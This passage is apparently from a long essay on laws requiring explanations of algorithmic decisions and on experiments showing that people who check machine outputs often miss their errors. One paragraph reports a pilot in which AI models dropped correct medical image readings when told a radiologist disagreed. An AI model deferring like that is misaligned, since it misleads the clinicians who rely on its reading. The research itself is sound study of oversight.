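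The most important requirement for machine learning is *maîtrise*, or mastery. The authority must have enough command of the processing, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and in intelligible form how their case was processed. The Conseil concludes that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision.

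This ban is narrow. An agency can train a model on past cases, freeze its weights, test it and use it. It can retrain the model every month if it validates each new version, and it can let a constantly changing system advise an official who makes the decision. The ban also covers only administrative decisions, so it does not restrict banks.

The duty to explain probably restricts learned models more than the ban does. A frozen neural network never revises its rules, but its owner may still be unable to explain in detail why it refused somebody. The Conseil did not specify how much detail is enough or what validation involves. It also left open whether an authority has "defined" the criteria in advance if it chooses the training data and lets a program find the weights. If that doesn't count as defining them, French authorities can hardly use machine learning alone for any individual decision.

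### Houston: could a teacher check her score?

From the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares how much a teacher's pupils improve on standardised tests with the average improvement across the state. The district divided this difference by its standard error, which measures how far the figure might be off by chance. If a teacher's pupils improved by 4 points less than average and the standard error was 2, her index was −4 ÷ 2 = −2.00. That put her in the second-lowest of five bands, while an index of −2.01 would have put her in the lowest.

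The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. According to the evidence in the case, SAS kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores it received. The district conceded that teachers could not recalculate their own scores. The teachers' expert also failed to recalculate them, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. Even when somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

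The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), applied the constitutional rule that government may not take away a protected job without a fair procedure. It relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers dismissed over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed and so could not be retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director. Houston's teachers were in much the same position. The district replied that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, but the judge did not believe that an officer could freely ignore the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

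The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. If a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair procedure, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The ruling allowed the claim to go to trial, and the parties then settled. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them.

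The teachers won only on the point about checking. The judge separated the question of whether the score was calculated correctly from whether it measures good teaching. On the second question he sided with the district, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A district could therefore dismiss teachers using a crude measure, as long as the teachers could check the arithmetic.

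### Italy: what rule did the software apply?

In 2016 Italy's education ministry used software to assign recently hired teachers to schools around the country. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces even though there were vacancies in the provinces they had asked for. The ministry maintained that the algorithm merely put ministry directives into mathematical form, but this was hard to confirm. A teachers' union official quoted in the newspaper Molise Tabloid cited an expert analysis and asked the ministry why parts of the code were missing.

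According to Galetta and D'Ancona's *Italy* (2026), the regional court in Rome objected to the automation itself. In one ruling, TAR Lazio's *sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), it also said that unless the authority states its reasons, neither the teacher nor, later, a judge can follow its logic.

In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472*, the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, held that authorities should generally be encouraged to automate repetitive work, since software is fast and free of negligence and dishonesty. It saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions from automation. But it set two minimum guarantees for any use of an algorithm in a public decision. The algorithm must be fully knowable, and the decision must belong to the authority that holds the legal power, which must itself be able to verify that the result is logical and lawful.

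Full knowability covers who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it assigns and which data it treats as relevant. The authority must also accompany the technical formula with an explanation of the legal rule behind it. Suppliers cannot refuse disclosure on grounds of confidentiality, because a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. The court added that a person must be able to confirm or overrule the result, and that the algorithm must not discriminate.

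In the Consiglio di Stato's judgment no. 2270 of April 2019, the teachers had proved particular breaches of the law. They did not have to do so in the December case, because nobody could understand how the software had allocated the posts, and that alone was enough to invalidate the procedure.

This ruling comes closest to the argument that whoever answers for a system must be able to follow it, although the answerable party is a public body and not a named individual. It may also be the hardest for a learned model to satisfy. If the ministry was right about its software, officials could translate the code back into a written directive. A model trained on past cases has no directive behind it, so an official who described its weights as a legal rule would be inventing one. In a 2025 decision quoted in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025), the same court distinguished algorithmic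 decisions from software that merely supports a human decision, and treated such software as an ordinary office aid. This distinction may give authorities a way around the problem.

### The EU: what must a refused customer learn?

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. An automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. EU data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, whether a company or a public authority makes them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

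A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK needed, and the expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked her score in roughly the way the Houston teachers wanted to check theirs.

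The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies. The right exists to let people give their side and contest the decision, and most people could not tell from a complex formula what to contest.

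The judgment suggests that an explanation might be acceptable if it tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. If CK learned that she would have passed with two more years at the same address, she could check whether the company had her address history right. The company can find out how the result would change by rerunning the model with altered data, as in the earlier postcode example.

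A short explanation is also easier to get wrong, or to fake, than a formula. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the calculation, but CK cannot detect a mismatch by reading it, which was the Vienna court's worry. Part of the solution is to let an institution examine information the customer cannot see. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). That body then balances the secret against the person's rights, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but under the judgment, that blanket exclusion is incompatible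 with EU law.

The GDPR right that CK used applies to decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Someone affected by such a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, the organisation using the system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

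Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model works internally. An employer might be able to comply by saying that it rejected everyone the software ranked below 50th, and that the applicant's lack of a driving licence counted against her. That is more than most applicants learn now, but whether the employer can truthfully cite the licence depends on what its supplier can tell it. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it.

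### Missing records

Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), argue that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation must explain a decision, but that the organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. A single decision may involve a model from one company, software from another, a cloud service and the user's own business rules. Many organisations log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version and other details needed to rerun the decision, or the threshold that turned a score into a refusal. A system that passed its tests in spring may also behave differently by autumn.

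Without these records, an organisation cannot reliably rerun or explain a past decision, because it can only describe how the system works now, which may differ from how it worked then. Under the French decision, an authority without them has arguably lost its mastery of the processing. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control, which might not include the supplier's.

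Houston's district had the same problem in 2011, and it had signed its contract voluntarily. Small buyers may have no choice but to accept a system that comes without records, though a large buyer can refuse it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. Requiring only deployers to explain decisions will do little to fix this unless they can demand the records from whoever holds them.

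### England: what did the official know beforehand?

English courts can take a different route and examine what officials should have found out before they acted. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped an approved plan to abolish its grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils for them, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. The court held that he had to ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He had not established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

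In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that this duty to inquire applies to officials who follow an AI recommendation. Britain's safeguards for automated decisions do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so the person affected may have no other right to rely on. Huq maintains that if a recommendation materially influences the decision, the official should have looked into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. For example, a housing officer who follows a risk score might need to know whether anyone had tested the system on applicants like the one in front of her, but she would not need to know how it calculates the score. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in local decision making*, similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where its key inputs came from.

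But courts rarely find a breach of this duty. Deciding what to investigate is mainly up to the authority, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test can work for AI, because the more heavily an official relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about the system's reliability. Judges may sometimes require more inquiry. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, reads a recent case on immigration detention as imposing a heavier duty of inquiry than lawyers had assumed.

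Huq's version is practical because a judge can adopt it without changing the law. But it gives officials a reason to play down how much they relied on the machine. An English judge would therefore have to look at the authority's targets and habits, as the Houston judge did, instead of taking its word. An authority might also satisfy the test with a favourable accuracy report from the supplier, which would offer little protection if nobody outside the company had checked it.

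### Recomputation, explanation or evidence

The table sets out what each rule demands, and what happens when the method is secret.

| Rule | What somebody must be able to do | If the method is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, 2017 | The teacher can test whether her score is correct | The district cannot use the score to dismiss her |
| France, 2018 | The authority can explain in detail how it handled the case | The authority cannot decide by that algorithm alone |
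| Italy, 2019 | The authority can state the legal rule behind the software and verify the result | The supplier must accept disclosure |
| EU court, 2025 | The company can explain the procedure and principles it applied | A court or regulator sees the secret and decides how much the person gets |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer can explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Other EU or national law may limit the right |
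| Tameside, as Huq reads it | The official can show reasonable inquiries into the system's suitability and reliability | No settled rule |

Only the Houston ruling is mainly about being able to recompute a score, which an expert with a computer could do for the teacher. The others call for reasons or, in Huq's case, for evidence about the system as a whole, such as test results. Meeting one of these demands can leave another unmet. A company that published its neural network and all its data would largely satisfy the Texas judge, but the EU court would still require an explanation that a customer could understand. The EU court might accept a clear explanation that a regulator had checked in private, but this would still give a Houston teacher no way to test her score.

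The phrase "follow or reproduce" in the original argument therefore treats as alternatives two things that courts consider different rights. The cryptographic proofs that Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed could show a Houston teacher, without revealing the code, that SAS had run its program correctly, though she would still need to check her pupils' test results. The proofs would not give CK any reasons for the decision.

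## Do people who check machine outputs catch the errors?

Several of these rules depend on a person who can overrule the software, which only helps if that person notices when the software is wrong. In experiments, people who check a machine's output catch some of its errors, but often fewer than they would have caught by doing the task themselves. They can still be more accurate overall, because the machine is right much more often than it is wrong.

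### Following bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because software marked a harmless spot. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Asking people to double-check every alert may reduce commission errors, but it doesn't reduce omission errors, since those cases produce no alert.

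Much of the early research concerned pilots. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a much-cited experiment in 1999, which *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that signalled when to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

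The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to flag six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the correct information was on the screen. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, students with the aid guessed that it was about 82 per cent reliable, lower than the true figure of 94 per cent.

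Professional pilots made errors similar to those of students in a flight game, who have little reason to be careful. Aviation Today (2000) describes a test in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough evidence to do so.

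### The same errors in medicine

Doctors and medical students make both kinds of error too. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients. The researchers varied whether the prescribing software gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Correct alerts reduced missed prescribing errors by 38 to 47 per cent, depending on the difficulty of the case, and incorrect alerts increased them by 24 to 33 per cent. When the software warned of a problem that did not exist, students accepted the warning more than half the time.

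Experts can be good at correcting a machine's suggestions and still overlook what it left out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled medical terms in clinical notes, some with suggestions from software and some without. The typical expert without suggestions found 64 per cent of the terms made up of several words, while the typical expert with them found 31 per cent. Everyone who worked without suggestions labelled "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the right side of the heart, but only 46 per cent of those with suggestions did.

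*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

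| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI rating was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI rating was wrong. The fall in accuracy is probably larger than the harm done by the wrong ratings. Every mammogram came with a rating, so the figures in the middle column include any help from correct ratings, and nobody measured how the same radiologists would have done alone. The AI product was also fake, and it was wrong on 30 per cent of the later mammograms.

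### Why people miss the errors

A person who accepts a wrong output may not have looked at the other evidence, may have looked without taking it in, or may have understood it but trusted the output more. Researchers have proposed four main causes: saving effort, time pressure, the machine's apparent authority and long runs without an error.

The most intuitive explanation for missed errors is that people want to save effort. Checking takes work, and if the machine is usually right, most of that work changes nothing. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. She and her colleagues also compared the computer to a teammate. People clap less loudly in a group than alone, and they may likewise try less hard when they share a task with a machine.

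In *Bias in the Loop*, the largest recent test of whether people catch a machine's errors, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

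The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer wrong suggestions when correcting takes extra effort. That is accurate but incomplete, because the workers who had to type a correction let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The extra effort made people less willing to reject any figure, right or wrong. The missed errors are still a concern for a hospital that cares more about them than about false objections.

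Whether workers caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on effort. They caught 82 per cent of the figures with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that broke the rules about which emissions count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Workers could spot a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but they had to understand the rules to spot a figure that broke them. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence, or because trying harder doesn't help people recognise an error they don't understand.

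Workers who liked AI and automation also missed more errors than sceptics did. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, so the task could not have influenced the answers. But fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed an AI's suggestions more closely when they had less time to decide. But the medical students were no more likely to accept false alerts when the researchers interrupted them or gave them harder cases. Most experiments are shorter than a working day, so they may underestimate how much tiredness and a queue of waiting cases affect checkers.

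Automation bias may depend less on the machine's authority than its name suggests. Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people, labelling some of it as from an AI and some as from a human expert. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) report in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* that wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried. People may find advice hard to ignore, whatever its source. Using a second AI model as the checker may not solve this. In a small pilot, Roy and colleagues gave AI models false findings about medical images the models had already read correctly. The most advanced model abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came as a radiologist's opinion, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool.

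Long runs without an error are harder to study, because an experiment would have to be long and mostly uneventful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, it made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, but three figures are too few to establish a track record.

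People rely less on a tool when they see it make errors, though perhaps not by enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten diagrams drawn by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five, a drop of less than a quarter, although the tool's success rate dropped by almost half, from 90% to 50%.

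As a machine improves, human checking becomes a harder safeguard to rely on, because the machine's errors become rarer and checkers have more reason to stop looking for them. Checkers may also lose the skill they need to find errors. Bengio and colleagues report a study of clinicians who had worked with AI support for three months. When they worked without it again, their tumour detection rate had dropped by about 6 percentage points.

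### When does a human checker improve the result?

A checker has to leave correct outputs alone as well as catch errors, and some experiments measure both abilities by comparing people alone, machines alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements studied, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

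They compared tasks with different scoring systems using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that one group scored 2.3 points lower than the other on average.

People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average g of −0.23. The result depended heavily on which one that was:

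- Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).
- Where the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI when identifying bird species. They scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. People who can barely recognise a fake review have little basis for overruling a more accurate program.

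Newer AI has not changed this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, which covers chatbots and other systems that produce text or images. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second result rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

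These results weaken the claim that a system deserves trust only if people check its work. On tasks where the machine is better, letting a person make the final decision tends to make decisions worse, and the number of such tasks is growing. But an organisation often doesn't know beforehand whether its staff or its software is better at a task. Average scores also usually count all errors equally. Most hospitals would still want a pharmacist to check prescriptions if she stopped one fatal dose, even if she lowered the average score by wrongly changing ten good prescriptions.

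### Cadets, recruiters and bankers

Most of the experiments used students or online workers, but two recent ones tested people closer to the job. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues studied 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education and had taken the same test in 2022.

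On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of about 8 and 18 per cent using a statistical model. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser was thoroughly tested as when they had read that testing was still going on, but this made little difference to the public.

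Military training may not be why the cadets did better than the public, because the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in the practice round against 52 per cent, and they knew more about AI. The researchers adjusted for both, but they could not randomly assign people to attend West Point, so other differences may have affected the results. The experiment also did not test for omission errors, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

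Both groups were recorded as rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure may overstate how often they did so. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to it, and the number of trials suggests that they counted people whose first answer was already right as rejecting the advice. Wrongly overruling a machine can still be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

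*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre on whether human overseers stop a biased system from discriminating. In the experiment, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

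The researchers had some professionals decide alone and showed others recommendations from either a neutral model, which ignored gender and nationality, or a biased one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. They warned the people using the biased model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but it influenced them just as much as the neutral model influenced the others. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the biased model favoured men. The neutral model removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

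Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They often overruled the models in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The biased model still changed the outcome, because small effects in the same direction add up over many decisions. A reviewer checking any one of those decisions might see nothing wrong.

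The experiment was a hard test of oversight because the professionals earned money for picking strong performers and nothing for being fair. Real recruiters may face similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should also monitor outcomes rather than rely on individual overseers alone. Ben Green takes a similar view, arguing that people cannot do what oversight policies require of them.

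### A trial in which radiologists did better with AI

A large Swedish trial seems to contradict much of this. Gommers and colleagues reported its results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With it, AI software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI.

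The contradiction disappears once one asks what each study measured. Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists do when the software is wrong. The Swedish trial measured how many cancers the whole arrangement found, including the many cases in which the software was right. Skitka's experiment shows how the two results can occur together, because she reported both. Out of the 100 events, the average student got this many right:

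- **On the 88 events where the aid was correct:** 83.0 with the aid and 71.9 without it.
- **On the 12 events where the aid failed:** 5.6 with the aid and 11.8 without it.
- **In total:** 88.7 with the aid and 83.7 without it.

The aid improved students' total score, even though it made them do much worse on the events where it failed. Students gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event when the aid worked and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. At those rates, the aid would no longer improve the total score once it failed on about one event in five, though students might have relied less on an aid that failed so often.

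The Swedish trial is good evidence for that way of screening, but it doesn't show that radiologists catch the software's mistakes. Some of the gain may have come from the software flagging cancers that a radiologist would have missed, and some from having two people read the riskiest mammograms. The trial also doesn't show how much the radiologists added, because no group had the software decide alone.

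Trials of people working with software can also find that accuracy falls. Roy and colleagues summarise a study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues of an older generation of software in American clinics, which measured accuracy as the chance that a reader would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy breast. Accuracy was 87 per cent with the software and 92 per cent without it. Even when software improves average results, the most skilled readers can do worse with it. In another study that Roy and colleagues summarise, such software slightly helped the least skilled readers, but the share of cancers detected by the six most skilled fell by 14.5 percentage points.

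Tests with planted errors have the opposite weakness, because they make problems far more common than they are in practice. For *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues planted 12 wrong results among 90 chest X-rays. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), a Swedish reading experiment by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

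People are worse at finding things that are rare. In "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. A laboratory test may therefore overstate how well checkers would catch rare errors at work, if errors are more common in the test. It could also understate this if the planted errors are more extreme than real ones, or if people take less care when no patient can come to harm.

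### Which remedies work?

People may catch more errors if they decide before they see the machine's output. In the flat-pricing experiments described earlier, people who first estimated each price themselves were better at correcting the model's mistakes. Kahn's participants also decided first, and they followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Deciding first should also help with omission errors, because people search the whole case before they know what the machine has flagged.

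A radiologist who reads every mammogram before looking at the software's marks saves no time, so a hospital that bought the software to shorten a queue will be under pressure to drop the rule that the person decides first. It could apply the rule to a random sample of cases, or only to those where an error would do the most harm. Deciding first also doesn't help when the person can't do the task at all, such as predicting schizophrenia from thousands of hospital records.

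The evidence that explanations help people work with AI is weaker than their popularity suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that adding an explanation made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose a left or right manoeuvre with help from an automated aid. Those who could see how the aid worked followed its wrong advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2026 update to the 2024 analysis found that people gained more from AI help in experiments that included explanations, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

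Explanations seem more likely to help people catch errors when checking them is easier than redoing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes in "Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" (2023). An AI told participants which exit was correct, and some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. On hard mazes, where following a drawn route is much quicker than solving the maze, seeing the route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. On easy mazes it made little difference.

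The emissions experiment supports the same conclusion, since workers were good at catching errors they could see by comparing two numbers. A program that summarises a contract should therefore cite the clause behind each statement so that a lawyer can read it. A list of the factors that influenced the program is less useful, because the lawyer cannot quickly tell whether the list is right.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because a trained person can question the advice they receive but has nothing to question when the system gives none. In the same experiment, crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. General warnings seem to help less than training, judging by the pilots who shut down a healthy engine and the recruiters who knew that their model was biased.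 Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, also list making people responsible for accuracy among the measures that have reduced automation bias in flight simulators.

Employers can also plant errors and record how many each checker catches. Airport security does something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too heavily on an AI system. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests that regulators could use such tests too. A company might now satisfy a checklist by showing that it trained its overseers and installed a stop button, whereas a test would require it to show that they notice bad outputs and correctly overrule them.

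There is little evidence yet that these drills make people better at catching an AI's real errors. Wolfe's experiment gives some reason for optimism, because planting errors makes errors less rare. But people might learn to recognise the planted errors instead, especially if whoever writes them can only think of well-known kinds of mistake. The om

issions that matter most may be of a kind nobody has thought of.

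Even if drills don't improve checking, they let an employer estimate how often its checkers notice mistakes, though the estimate is rough unless the employer plants many errors. If a checker catches 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80 per cent, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. Planting that many takes working time, and somebody has to remove every planted error before it reaches a patient or customer.

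## What makes human involvement more than a formality?

A European company may have a legal reason to involve a person in its software's decisions about customers, even if that person never catches an error. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents, but it generally has to offer safeguards, such as the chance to have a person intervene. If "solely" is read literally, the article stops applying as soon as a clerk clicks "confirm" on each decision, whether or not the clerk has read the file.

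*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, describes two legal functions of human review. It determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and the company must also provide it. Both functions require someone to decide how much review is enough.

### Courts look past the signature

The EU Court of Justice closed part of the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed one for a decision it had not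 made, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. A loan officer's final signature therefore did not stop the scoring from counting as an automated decision. The judges did not specify how strong the reliance must be, so a lender that refuses most low scorers but makes regular exceptions cannot be sure whether the scoring it relies on counts as an automated decision.

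In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in closing several drivers' accounts. Uber's software had detected signs of fraud, and Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team had then investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had believed this. But Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before the accounts were closed. The ruling matters because it required Uber to prove that its employees were meaningfully involved. A driver cannot see what happens inside a risk team, so a company that relies on human involvement should have to produce the evidence for it.

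### Britain's new test

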